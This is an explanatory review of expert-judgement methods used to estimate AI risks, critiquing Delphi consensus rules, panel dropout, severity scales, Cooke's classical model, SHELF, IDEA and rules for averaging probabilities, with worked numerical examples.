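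The responsibility rating combined whether an actor ought to lead, whether it has the skills and resources to act, and whether it contributes to the harm, and these answers can differ for the same actor. On fraud, one panellist insisted that governance actors were "minimally responsible", because a judge is not responsible for crime in the way a criminal is. Another gave them extreme responsibility because protecting the public ultimately falls to them. They gave opposite ratings partly because one was thinking about who causes the harm and the other about who has a duty to stop it, so both might still want the same law against AI-assisted fraud.

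The question that went to all 272 panellists, which asked for their three main concerns, produced little agreement. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, named by 26.8% of the panel, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. An even spread of choices would have given each risk 12.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity. Perhaps people who do not study overreliance worry about it more than those who do, or perhaps the severity scale leaves out some of the ways it troubles people.

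### What counted as a catastrophe

The researchers needed a single scale for risks as different as data leaks and biological weapons, so they adapted one from existing frameworks. It has definitions for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
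| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

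If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, panellists were to use the highest level that applied. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic without killing anyone. A loss of $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of annual world economic output, so it is far more ordinary than a million deaths.

One panellist showed how easily unemployment could reach the threshold. If a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lose a year's work, they lose $100 billion in pay. The panellist added that this could happen even while society as a whole benefits from AI. Saeri and colleagues do not report how many of the points on "catastrophic" came from financial losses and how many from deaths. The 11% for inequality and unemployment could therefore mostly reflect lost income, while the 12% for weapons and cyberattacks may include many more scenarios with mass deaths.

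The scale also did not make clear whether to add up small losses. In several comments, panellists used $20 billion a year as the threshold for catastrophe, apparently because that makes $100 billion over five years. One of them thought AI-assisted scams had already passed that threshold. Someone who took "catastrophic" to mean a single huge event would have given fraud a much lower number, even if they expected criminals to steal the same amount.

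There is also a gap between "severe", which ends at $10 billion, and "catastrophic", which starts at $100 billion. A panellist reasonably asked which level to choose for losses in between, which unemployment or cybercrime could cause. Panellists would have raised the reported chance of catastrophe by rounding up or lowered it by rounding down, and nobody knows which was more common.

Saeri and colleagues explained that the gap came from a late correction. "Catastrophic" originally began at $10 billion. Six experts who tested the questionnaire while thinking aloud found this too low, and estimates suggested that cybercrime already cost more than that each year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion, in line with other work on global catastrophes, and decided against a sixth level because it would make the task harder and add little precision.

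The higher threshold for "catastrophic" is more consistent with the threshold for "severe". At the bottom of "severe", 100 casualties are equivalent to $100 million, or $1 million each. At the bottom of "catastrophic", a million deaths are equivalent to $100 billion, or $100,000 each. The original threshold would have made that $10,000 each, even further from the figure for "severe". But the researchers could have closed the gap without a sixth level by extending "severe" to $100 billion.

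They also admitted that the harms at each level might not be equivalent. Permanent authoritarian rule, for example, might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of one million. They considered some imprecision unavoidable in a single scale covering 24 risks, and proposed a separate Delphi study to agree on better definitions. This is a fair defence of using the scale for rough sorting, but it gives less support to treating 10% as an important dividing line.

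The MIT AI Risk Initiative's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most established frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". The paper cites guidelines for dam safety in support. The comparison is easier to accept for risks where panellists had mass deaths in mind than for those where the "catastrophe" may be the sum of many scams or lost salaries.

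It is also difficult to decide how much of the harm to attribute to AI. One panellist discussed a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some groups of patients, some of whom miss out on transplants as a result. The study's instructions did not settle whether to count all the resulting deaths or only those beyond what would have happened with the test doctors would otherwise have used. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on an online forum, a reader named Vasco Grilo raised a similar doubt. He asked whether AI might merely be present in dangers that already existed, if experts would give much the same probabilities for harm from all causes. A third scenario, in which AI stops advancing, could have helped to answer him.

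The scale had no column for harm to AI systems, although "AI welfare and rights" was one of the 24 risks. Panellists were told to use the column on human and civil rights and adapt it as they saw fit. Some found this hard, and panellists did not all rate the same thing. One considered both how likely people are to mistreat AI systems that can suffer and how likely people are to make harmful decisions because they wrongly believe that AI systems can suffer. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to infer from its low ratings that it is unimportant. However, they still included it in their statement that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

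### Changes of mind between rounds

Neither the paper nor its supplement gives figures for how much the answers changed between rounds. The histograms and averages in the results do not show whether the panel's answers converged, diverged or hardly changed. Saeri and colleagues have posted their data online, which may allow others to work this out.

The supplement contains a selection of comments, including some in which panellists explain why they changed a rating. One had rated education "minimally vulnerable" to risks from many AI systems acting together. After reading the other comments, this panellist raised the rating to "highly vulnerable", reasoning that tutoring programs and grading systems could pass errors to one another and combine private data about students. Another raised the severity rating for competitive dynamics after deciding that many serious accidents could be traced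 to companies cutting corners on safety.

Other panellists saw the majority view and rejected it. One wrote that their answer on false information might not match the consensus, but kept rating every actor at least "highly vulnerable" because software developers also rely on search results and bug reports that AI has polluted. Another thought the majority was wrong to place the main responsibility for security flaws on the companies that build models, and preferred to place it on those that deploy them.

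These comments show that at least some panellists weighed other people's reasons when they used the feedback, as the designers of Delphi intended. They cannot show how common this was, because the researchers picked three to five excerpts per risk for being clear, concrete and representative. A panellist who simply moved toward the most common answer in the histogram would also have had little reason to write about it.

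### The rule for declaring consensus

A consensus criterion is the numerical rule a study uses to decide whether its panel agrees on an item. Saeri and colleagues used one only for vulnerability and responsibility. They set none for severity because the usual rules apply to single ratings, and panellists had given a spread of probabilities. Where the study reports a 10% chance that a risk will cause a catastrophe, the figure is therefore an average of widely differing answers, not a declared consensus.

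In the paper, consensus on vulnerability and responsibility requires at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. Suppose 15% of a panel rate an actor's vulnerability at 3, 50% rate it at 4 and 35% rate it at 5. The median is 4 and every rating is within one point of it, but only 50% are exactly on it, so the panel has not reached consensus.

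The same panel would reach consensus under a different rule that requires at least 80% of ratings to be on two neighbouring points, because 85% of its ratings are at 4 or 5. Neither rule is always stricter than the other. A panel with 4% of ratings at 2, 17% at 3, 62% at 4 and 17% at 5 would reach consensus under the paper's rule but not under the 80% rule, because at most 79% of its ratings are on any two neighbouring points.

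The paper's own rule also appears in three versions. The methods section requires more than 60% of ratings to fall on the median, the supplement requires more than 50%, and the chart captions mention only the 90% within one point. The table applies each version to three invented panels.

| Ratings | Methods section (over 60% on the median) | Supplement (over 50% on the median) | Chart captions (90% within one point only) | 80% on two neighbouring points |
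|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% at 3, 50% at 4, 35% at 5 | No consensus | No consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| 8% at 3, 37% at 4, 55% at 5 | No consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| 4% at 2, 17% at 3, 62% at 4, 17% at 5 | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | No consensus |

The choice of consensus rule affects one of the study's main findings about agreement. Saeri and colleagues examined every pairing of an actor with a risk and found that the panel reached consensus on 81% of those with a median vulnerability of 5, but only 14% of those with a median of 3. They concluded that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable and less about who is moderately so.

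Part of this pattern comes from the scale. Because 5 is the highest rating, a median of 5 means that the middle rating and all those above it are 5. More than half the panel must then have answered 5, which meets the supplement's requirement of over 50% and comes close to the 60% in the methods section. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee a majority. If 30% answer 2, 40% answer 3 and 30% answer 4, everyone is within a point of the median, but the panel meets neither requirement.

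The top of the scale can create agreement even under the captions' version, which has no requirement about the median itself. For example, two panels might have private opinions with the same bell-curve spread, a standard deviation of one point, and everyone might round to the nearest rating available. If the first panel's opinions centre on 3, about 38% answer 3 and 87% answer between 2 and 4, so there is no consensus. If the second panel's opinions centre on 5, the highest rating, everyone who would have answered 6 or 7 has to answer 5. About 69% then answer 5 and 93% answer 4 or 5, which is a consensus under all three versions.

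This may not account for the whole difference between 81% and 14%. The panel also reached consensus that companies supplying computing power and data have low vulnerability, usually with a median rating of 2. A median of 2 does not require half the ratings to fall on the same point, so some of that agreement is probably real. To separate real agreement from the effect of the scale, the researchers could publish the full spread of ratings for each pairing, or repeat some questions on a scale with more points at the top.

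Saeri and colleagues considered other criteria, including whether the panel's answers had stopped changing from one round to the next. They preferred their own rule because readers would find it easier to interpret. Unlike agreement alone, a stability test would have shown whether the panel had finished revising its answers by November or would have changed them further in a fourth round.

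## What convergence and disagreement in a panel show

Panellists' answers in a Delphi study usually end up closer together than they started. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that in most cases a wide spread of first-round answers narrowed in every later round. This narrowing does not by itself show that the panel is getting closer to the truth. People can also converge on a wrong answer, so it matters why they changed their minds.

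### Learning or drifting

Panellists may converge because they learn from one another, as when someone reads a fact or an argument they had overlooked and corrects their estimate. They may also drift toward the majority because they doubt themselves, dislike standing out or want to finish the questionnaire. The range of estimates narrows in both cases, but learning should move the panellists who had overlooked something, whereas conformity should move those outside the majority.

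If panellists converge because they are learning, those who knew least should change their answers most, and those with good reasons for an unusual answer should keep it. The group's answer should move toward the better evidence, even if only a minority had that evidence at first. Panellists who see only the median should converge less than those who also see reasons. If panellists are instead drifting toward the median, those furthest from it should move most, regardless of what they know, and seeing the median alone should be enough to move them.

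Drift toward the median can make a panel look far more certain without improving its answer. Suppose every panellist moves halfway to the median at each revision. Someone who began 40 points above it is 20 points above after one revision, 10 after two and 5 after three. By then the range of answers has shrunk to an eighth of its original width, but the median is unchanged because nobody has crossed it.

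A panellist can have good reason to move toward the group's median answer. A lawyer on an AI panel who has to estimate how long it takes to repair a power grid may do well to trust the other panellists' median rather than guess. But the group gains little from this, since the lawyer's new answer only repeats what the others already said.

To tell learning from drift, a researcher has to follow each panellist from round to round, ideally on questions with known answers.

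### Sackman's attack on Delphi

The harshest criticism of Delphi came from RAND, where the method was developed. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) drew on about 150 Delphi studies and argued that most of the agreement they reported had little value. He reserved the term "authentic consensus" for agreement that people reach by informing and challenging one another. He thought Delphi presented the median to panellists as the "correct" answer and then wore down anyone who resisted. By the third or fourth round, even stubborn panellists might give in to spare everyone another round.

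Some of his best evidence came from Dalkey, who reported on an extensive set of Delphi experiments that RAND ran in the spring and summer of 1968. Showing panellists only the medians produced as much consensus as showing them medians with reasons, as one would expect if panellists drift toward the median.

Sackman compared this with an experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. Sherif put people in a dark room with one fixed point of light, which appears to wander because the eye has nothing to compare it with. Each person first estimated alone how far the light moved, then did so in a group of two or three over three more sessions, hearing the others' estimates. The estimates in each group differed widely at first but soon settled close to a shared figure, even though the light had not moved.

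He also cited a 1938 study in which McGregor asked people to predict the next year's membership of the Communist Party of the United States. Among the 246 people who received no information, the middle half of the answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. Among another 376 people who saw the true figures for the past five years, the middle half ran from 33,000 to 38,000. McGregor then gave the first group figures that were five times too high, and the middle half of their new answers ran from 160,000 to 180,000. Relative to the size of the estimates, the misled group agreed slightly more closely than the group given the true figures.

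The two experiments show that close agreement can go with a large error. Neither was a Delphi study, so they don't show how often this happens when experts exchange arguments. Sherif's subjects had no reasons to offer one another, whereas a panellist who has audited AI systems may know something the others don't. McGregor's subjects received the false figures from the researcher, not from fellow panellists.

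Sackman also complained about hasty answers, a complaint that applies to any long questionnaire. As a panellist in a Delphi study of home communication services, he timed himself answering 207 questions and averaged 19 seconds on each. He told the organiser he had no confidence in such answers. The median respondent to the 2023 survey of AI company practices probably answered even faster. Repeating a question helps people think harder about it only if they take the time to do so.

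Sackman concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and urged people not to use it until experiments had validated it. He was more careful in the body of the report, where he wrote that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were invalid. He also did not systematically compare Delphi with other forecasting methods, so even if all his criticisms are right, they don't show whether a committee would do better.

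Defenders replied within a year. Joseph Coates argued that Sackman had missed the point, since people turn to Delphi for considered judgement where science cannot supply an answer. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies were poor but objected to blaming the method for bad applications. His objection is fair, but it would be more convincing if good applications reliably gave accurate answers, which researchers can test.

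### Accuracy in experiments

Researchers usually test a panel by asking it questions whose answers they can check, then comparing the last round's results with those from other ways of combining judgements. Two reviews of these studies reached rather different conclusions.

*An Evaluation of Delphi* (Woudenberg, 1991) found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other methods of judgement. It attributed consensus mainly to pressure to conform, conveyed to panellists through the statistical summary. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) was more favourable. It counted 12 studies in which Delphi groups did better than a simple average of separate answers, two in which they did worse and two ties. Compared with groups that met and talked, Delphi groups did better in five comparisons, worse in one and equally well in two. Delphi had no consistent advantage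 over other structured procedures.

The evidence that Delphi beats simple averages is stronger than the evidence that it beats ordinary discussion. If Delphi made no difference and the studies were independent, it would win at least 12 of 14 decided comparisons with simple averages less than 1% of the time. It would win at least five of six against ordinary discussion about 11% of the time, so that advantage could easily be luck. A count of wins also doesn't show how large they were.

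Rowe and Wright warned that the typical laboratory Delphi differs from the method as originally conceived. Panellists are often students with no special knowledge, and they may receive little more than averages as feedback. Real panels could perform better than the experiments suggest, because experts have more to teach one another. But the favourable results come largely from settings unlike a panel of AI experts.

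Woudenberg could be right about conformity even if Delphi improves accuracy, because the effect depends on who conforms. Suppose the true value is 100 and five people answer 20, 30, 40, 90 and 110. The mean is 58 and the median is 40. If the two lowest move halfway to the median and the two best-informed people, who answered 90 and 110, keep their answers, the mean rises to 61. If the two best-informed people move halfway instead, the mean falls to 46. The panel converges and the median stays at 40 in both cases, but the mean gets closer to the true value only when the best-informed people keep their answers.

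Seeing other people's reasons might help panellists judge when to keep their own answers. In an experiment, Rowe and Wright (1996) compared forecasters who saw other people's reasons with some who saw averages and some who saw nothing new. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes tended to be improvements. But when forecasters in a study by Bolger and colleagues (2011) saw both the majority's opinion and the reasons behind people's answers, the majority's opinion influenced them more.

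An organiser who wants panellists to learn should probably show them reasons before the median, or leave the median out. Knowing which argument changed panellists' minds is more useful to a reader than knowing that the range of estimates halved.

### Who leaves between rounds

A panel can also converge without anyone changing their mind. Suppose eight panellists rate a proposal on a five-point scale, and two answer 1, four answer 4 and two answer 5. Support is 75%. If the two opponents are tired of being outvoted and skip the next round, support rises to 100%.

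Dissenters may have more reason than other panellists to leave the panel, particularly if the organisers keep asking them to justify themselves. Researchers can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of panellists who stayed with those of panellists who left, but only if they know which panellist gave which answers.

Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, could not make this check because the university's ethics committee had required fully anonymous answers, which prevented them from linking one person's replies across rounds. They invited 231 experts to a three-round Delphi study that ran from October 2019 to October 2020, and received 41, 26 and 43 usable replies. At least 17 people in the last round had therefore given no usable reply in the second.

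Medical researchers often use Delphi studies to write clinical guidance, and they have developed guidelines for reporting these studies. CREDES (2017) covers palliative care, and ACCORD (2024), a 35-item checklist, covers consensus methods throughout biomedicine. Researchers who follow these guidelines explain, among other things, how they chose the panel, what they counted as consensus and how many people took part in each round. AI researchers could follow most of this advice unchanged.

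Better reporting would make it easier to spot agreement that depends on dropout or on a rule chosen after the results came in. Readers still could not tell learning from drift unless researchers also published each panellist's anonymised answers from each round.

### Questions with no single right answer

Many questions about AI policy have no correct answer for a panel to converge on. Suppose ten panellists consider whether police should be allowed to use live facial recognition, and five strongly agree while five strongly disagree. The median is "neutral", a position that none of them holds. If everyone moved to the middle in the next round, the organisers could announce a consensus, but lawmakers would learn less about the dispute from that result than from the first round.

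Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi in 1970 as a way to draw out the strongest case for each position and the assumptions behind it, while leaving the decision to whoever had the authority to make it. Panellists typically rate each option separately for desirability, feasibility and importance. These separate ratings help show whether panellists who reject an international treaty on AI think it would be harmful or just think it will never happen.

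In a policy Delphi, a disagreement that persists over several rounds can be a useful result, provided the organisers find out why the panellists disagree. Some disagreements are about facts, and further research may settle them. Others arise because panellists have different values or interpret the same words differently.

Ojanen and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Alon and colleagues, *The future of artificial intelligence*, to support their claim that very few Delphi studies, if any, had examined AI governance and its specific mechanisms before theirs. Most Delphi studies of AI had dealt with its use in fields such as healthcare, education and manufacturing. Those that covered policy or ethics mostly discussed general principles. Ojanen and colleagues believe theirs is the first policy Delphi on the governance of AI itself.

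### What European experts wanted and expected

The European study ran between April and June 2024 and was published in December 2025. It is small, with 22 of its 29 panellists answering the first round and 19 the second. In the first round, panellists rated how desirable and how probable various developments were, from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral. The table gives the mean ratings for the six developments they considered desirable on average.

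| Development | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties or international bodies provide robust global AI governance by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| The EU sets up new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance, such as citizen panels | 4.14 | 2.82 |
| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems become central to the EU's approach | 3.95 | 3.09 |
| The EU's AI Office becomes a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
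| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on ever larger AI models in the next few years | 3.33 | 2.68 |

Ojanen and colleagues call this a "desirability-probability gap" and treat it as one of their two main findings. They conclude that experts strongly supported global governance and citizen participation but saw them as the most improbable developments. The ratings support a milder version of this conclusion. Panellists did rate every item as more desirable than probable, and the two they wanted most were among the three they thought least likely. But the item they thought least likely, restricting large models, was also the one they wanted least. The mean rating of 2.91 for global governance is also very close to neutral, so the panel was doubtful about it rather than convinced that it would fail.

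The gap is still useful to a policymaker. Since experts called citizen panels desirable but doubtful, it is worth asking what stands in the way. In their comments, many panellists wanted to use citizen participation carefully, where it would be most effective, so that it did not become tokenistic.

The claim that experts put citizen participation last when they had to choose is much weaker. Panellists ranked five priorities for AI governance from 1 to 5, and the researchers added up the ranks, so a lower total means a higher priority. Transparency, fairness and trustworthiness came first with 59 points. Safety evaluations and access to computing power had 63 each, antitrust and open-source policies had 64, and citizen participation had 66. With 21 people ranking five items, each item would score 63 if the panel had no overall preference, only three points below participation's total. If one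 panellist who ranked participation fifth and antitrust and open-source policies second had swapped the two, participation would have tied for second place overall.

Another question in the same round had a different result. It asked panellists to choose the three most important gaps in the EU's approach to AI regulation from a list of ten. When the researchers weighted the choices by rank, the lack of ways for civil society and citizens to participate came second, behind the power of the largest American AI companies. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that experts who are forced to rank favour technical and regulatory measures, perhaps because these seem more feasible. The two ranking questions are poor evidence for this because their results were opposite, though the suggestion may be right. Panellists had also complained that they considered many options equally important, and the researchers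 dropped ranking questions from the second round.

The second main finding is better supported. When 18 panellists rated what would keep EU regulation of AI up to date, 12 gave the highest mark to sufficient resources for enforcement authorities. Its mean rating was 4.44, compared with 3.61 for a technology-neutral definition of AI and 3.39 for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. The EU has relied on both of the lower-rated measures to keep its laws from becoming outdated. Only one of the second-round respondents came from industry, but Ojanen and colleagues argue that this matters less for this finding because companies also want legal certainty.

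The written answers show why a policy Delphi should collect more than ratings. Panellists rated the size of the risks from AI similarly, but their comments showed that some worried about harms to society in the near or medium term and others about threats to human survival. In their comments on the AI Act, respondents agreed that its definitions were broad but disagreed about whether this was good. One called them too broad and ambiguous, whereas others thought the breadth made the Act flexible.

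### A panel that reached no consensus

Stahl and colleagues hoped their panel would agree and were surprised when it did not. Their study was part of SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI and big data. In the first round, panellists listed ethical and human rights problems and possible remedies. In the second, they rated 52 remedies for desirability, feasibility and probability. In the third, they chose up to three remedies for immediate action from the 15 with the highest average scores.

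The same gap between wishes and expectations appeared in the averages for all 52 remedies, which were 3.99 for desirability, 3.62 for feasibility and 3.21 for probability. Citizens' juries, which would assess the risks of AI technologies and propose responses, scored 2.82, the third lowest of all 52 remedies and the lowest of the 26 that were neither regulatory nor technical.

That score averages desirability, feasibility and probability, so it does not by itself show that experts disliked juries. But if they had found juries as desirable as the 2024 panel found new forms of citizen participation, their ratings for feasibility and probability would have had to average about 2.2. They probably found juries less desirable than that. They may also have objected to juries specifically, rather than to public involvement in general. In *Delphi Study Report*, Santiago, Stahl and colleagues (2020)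 note that only one person proposed juries in the first round, whereas five proposed dialogue and scrutiny by stakeholders. This broader idea, which the questionnaire described as including "the public at large", came third in the final round.

The combined score also favoured things that already existed. Investigative journalism had the highest score in the second round, 4.48, but received only five of the 117 votes in the third. Systematic testing of AI systems scored 3.90 in the second round and came first in the third with 16 votes. Panellists may have changed their minds after reading the summary of the second round, but it is at least as likely that different people answered, or that they did not consider journalism an urgent task for policymakers.

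Stahl and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of consensus. "AI" may be too broad a term to produce clear priorities, and the problems and remedies may be too entangled to rank separately. Both are plausible, but the study's design offers a simpler explanation. Panellists listed, then rated, then chose, so they never answered the same question twice and had no opportunity to revise their answers toward agreement. The study therefore shows that experts had varied priorities, not that discussion failed to reconcile them.

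The second round was also demanding. It asked for three ratings on each of 39 problems and 52 remedies, 273 in all, and the researchers admit that the effort reduced the number of replies.

SHERPA's panel placed no regulatory measures in its top 15 and 12 in its bottom 15. Santiago and colleagues nevertheless reported that the project would recommend stronger EU regulation and a European agency for AI, based on its other research. Four years later, about 80% of Ojanen and colleagues' panel opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation. The EU had adopted the AI Act by then, and the two panels contained different people, so comparing them cannot show whether expert opinion had changed.

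### Is the European study a Delphi?

The European study clearly has two of Delphi's four features, anonymity among panellists and a statistical group response. The other two, repeated rounds and feedback, are less clearly present because the second questionnaire had different questions and included only general findings from the first.

Ojanen and colleagues give several reasons for departing from usual practice. The first round had produced too much material to send back in full, and they wanted the second to examine specific policies. They admitted newcomers to hear as many perspectives as possible, and because newcomers had no earlier answers to refine, asking the panel for revisions made little sense. The researchers also saw no systematic differences between the ratings of the seven new and 12 returning members, although with so few people they could only have noticed large ones.

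These are good reasons not to seek consensus but less convincing reasons to limit feedback, because a policy Delphi also depends on participants responding to one another's arguments. The researchers could have sent everyone, including newcomers, a page with the main positions on each disputed question and asked for objections. Stahl and colleagues did something similar, sharing a 14-page summary after their first round and a six-page one after their second.

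A Delphi panel can favour strong enforcement even if its experts never had the chance to answer the opposing case, though readers may assume that they heard it and kept their view. In the European study, 17 of the 29 panellists took part in only one round. One who joined for the final round argued that a large European AI company would face the same competitive pressures as American ones and might serve citizens no better. The study ended with that round, so no one else on the panel had the chance to respond, including the ten who had left after the first round.

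## Probabilities of rare harms from expert judgement

The European panellists rated probability on a five-point scale, where a 4 could mean 60% to one person and 90% to another. In other studies, experts give percentages, which are easier to compare and use in calculations. But it is hard to say what would make a percentage correct for a harm that has never happened.

### What an expert's 10% means

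We can check a weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain by counting the wet days among a hundred days with that forecast. About ten wet days would indicate good calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. An expert who gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is stating a degree of belief rather than a frequency like this, because 2030 will come only once. The expert should find the catastrophe about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. Saeri and colleagues warn that their Delphi results "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

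Waiting until 2030 would hardly settle which expert was right. Suppose one expert gives a harm a 1% chance of occurring by then, another gives it 10%, and it doesn't occur. The first gave that outcome a 99% chance and the second 90%, so the evidence favours the first by only 1.1 to 1. Showing that the second expert's figures were too high would take something like fifty independent risks, all rated at 10%, with none occurring. If the figures were right, that would happen about once in 200 times.

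Researchers can still check experts' answers for contradictions. For example, a catastrophe cannot be more likely by 2030 than by 2050, but one participant in a large forecasting tournament reported seeing answers that implied this. Researchers can also test the same people on questions that will be resolved soon, on which forecasters often do well. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened. However, forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased, and the forecasts covered periods of hours to years, not decades.

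### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, a way to test experts before relying on them. The researcher adds seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the researcher knows or will soon learn. On a panel about AI and cybercrime, a seed question might be how many ransomware attacks companies reported to the police last month.

For each question, an expert gives three values that they believe the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If there are 20 seed questions and the expert is well calibrated, about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers should fall into these ranges, in order.

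The researcher then measures how far the actual shares, s, depart from the expected shares, p:

I(s,p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

I(s,p) is zero when s and p match exactly. If a perfectly calibrated expert answers N independent questions, 2N·I(s,p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability, under this distribution, that chance alone would produce a deviation at least as large as the expert's.

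For an invented expert, Anna, the four ranges contain 2, 8, 7 and 3 of the true answers. That gives 2N·I(s,p) of about 4.0 and a calibration score of 0.27, so her misses could easily be bad luck. For a second invented expert, Ben, each range contains 5 of the true answers. His value is 20.4 and his score is only about 0.00014, because half the answers lie outside the intervals that he thought would contain 90% of them.

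An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the classical model also has an information score, which measures how concentrated an expert's answers are compared with an even spread over all the values under consideration. If those values run from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15 on that question, and one who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04.

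An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the average information score, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The researcher rescales the weights to add up to one and uses them to average the experts' answers to the real questions. Anna still receives more than 99% of the weight if her information score is 0.5 and Ben's is 1.5. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands and information scores usually by much less, so a high information score usually cannot make up for poor calibration.

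The chi-square step requires independent questions. If ten of the twenty questions concern the same month of cybercrime, one unusual attack could push several true answers outside an expert's ranges, and the expert would seem less well calibrated than they are. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

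The simplest alternative to Cooke's weights is to weight every expert equally. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Cooke and Goossens compared the two methods in 45 studies, and Cooke's weights scored higher in 44. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they scored the results by calibration times information, the same product that sets Cooke's weights, and used the same seed questions.

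A fairer test uses some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the result. In 2017, Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies, and performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26. The gain came from information, because performance weights gave much narrower ranges on the unseen questions, though they were less well calibrated there than equal weights. Someone who mainly worries about the true value falling outside the range might reasonably prefer equal weights.

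Weighting experts by performance should help most when some of them are unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested this with language models in place of people. An equally weighted average was competitive when all the models were strong, but became fragile when the pool included unreliable ones.

Good seed questions are hard to write for rare AI harms. An expert might predict next month's ransomware figures accurately because they follow the trade press, but know nothing special about an attack that blacks out a country. Weighting can also make a small panel's estimate depend mostly on one or two people. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) cite the further objection that the weights themselves are uncertain, a problem that equal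 weighting avoids.

### The Sheffield framework and the IDEA protocol

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) relies on discussion instead of test scores. A facilitator gives the experts the available evidence, and each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, a median and quartiles. The facilitator turns each expert's values into a probability curve, shows the curves to the group and asks the experts to explain their differences. Finally, the group agrees on one curve to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

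The imaginary observer lets experts agree on a curve without giving up their own opinions. But the last step happens face to face, which brings back the dominant talkers and pressure to conform that Delphi's designers wanted to avoid, so the result depends heavily on the facilitator.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) falls between SHELF and Delphi. Experts investigate a question and answer it alone, discuss one another's answers, then privately give a second and final estimate. The researcher combines the final estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to negotiate a joint figure.

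In each IDEA question, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. People asked directly for a 90% range tend to make it too narrow. Letting experts choose their limits first and then state their confidence is meant to reduce this problem, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

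### Three ways to average five experts

Both Delphi and IDEA produce several estimates that the researcher has to combine. If five experts put the probability of some AI disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 70%, the mean is 17.6% and the median is 5%.

A third rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The five answers become 1/99, 2/98, 5/95, 10/90 and 70/30. Multiplying them together and taking the fifth root gives odds of 0.078, or a probability of about 7.2%.

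| Rule | Result | What it assumes | If the 70% were 90% | If the 1% were 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.6% | Each expert is equally likely to have the right view | 21.6% | 17.4% |
| Median | 5% | Only the order of the answers matters | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.2% | All five are noisy readings of the same odds, equally likely to be several times too high or too low | 9.2% | 1.9% |

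The mean is sensitive to high answers, and one expert's answer accounts for 14 of its 17.6 points. This sensitivity is appropriate if the panel is split between two theories of how AI works and nobody knows which is true, because a one-in-five chance that the alarmed expert is correct is worth worrying about. If that expert misread the question, however, the mean is misleading.

The median limits the effect of such mistakes because it doesn't depend on how extreme an answer is. But this also means that an extreme answer from an expert who had seen something the others missed would barely change the result. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to very low answers, and a single answer of zero would make the result zero, even if the expert typed "0%" to mean "negligible".

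Two studies can therefore report very different figures from identical answers. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues reports means, whereas the forecasting panels described below mostly report medians.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the first large attempt to have AI experts and superforecasters argue about these probabilities. Superforecasters are generalists selected for their accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and most of the others were specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or climate.

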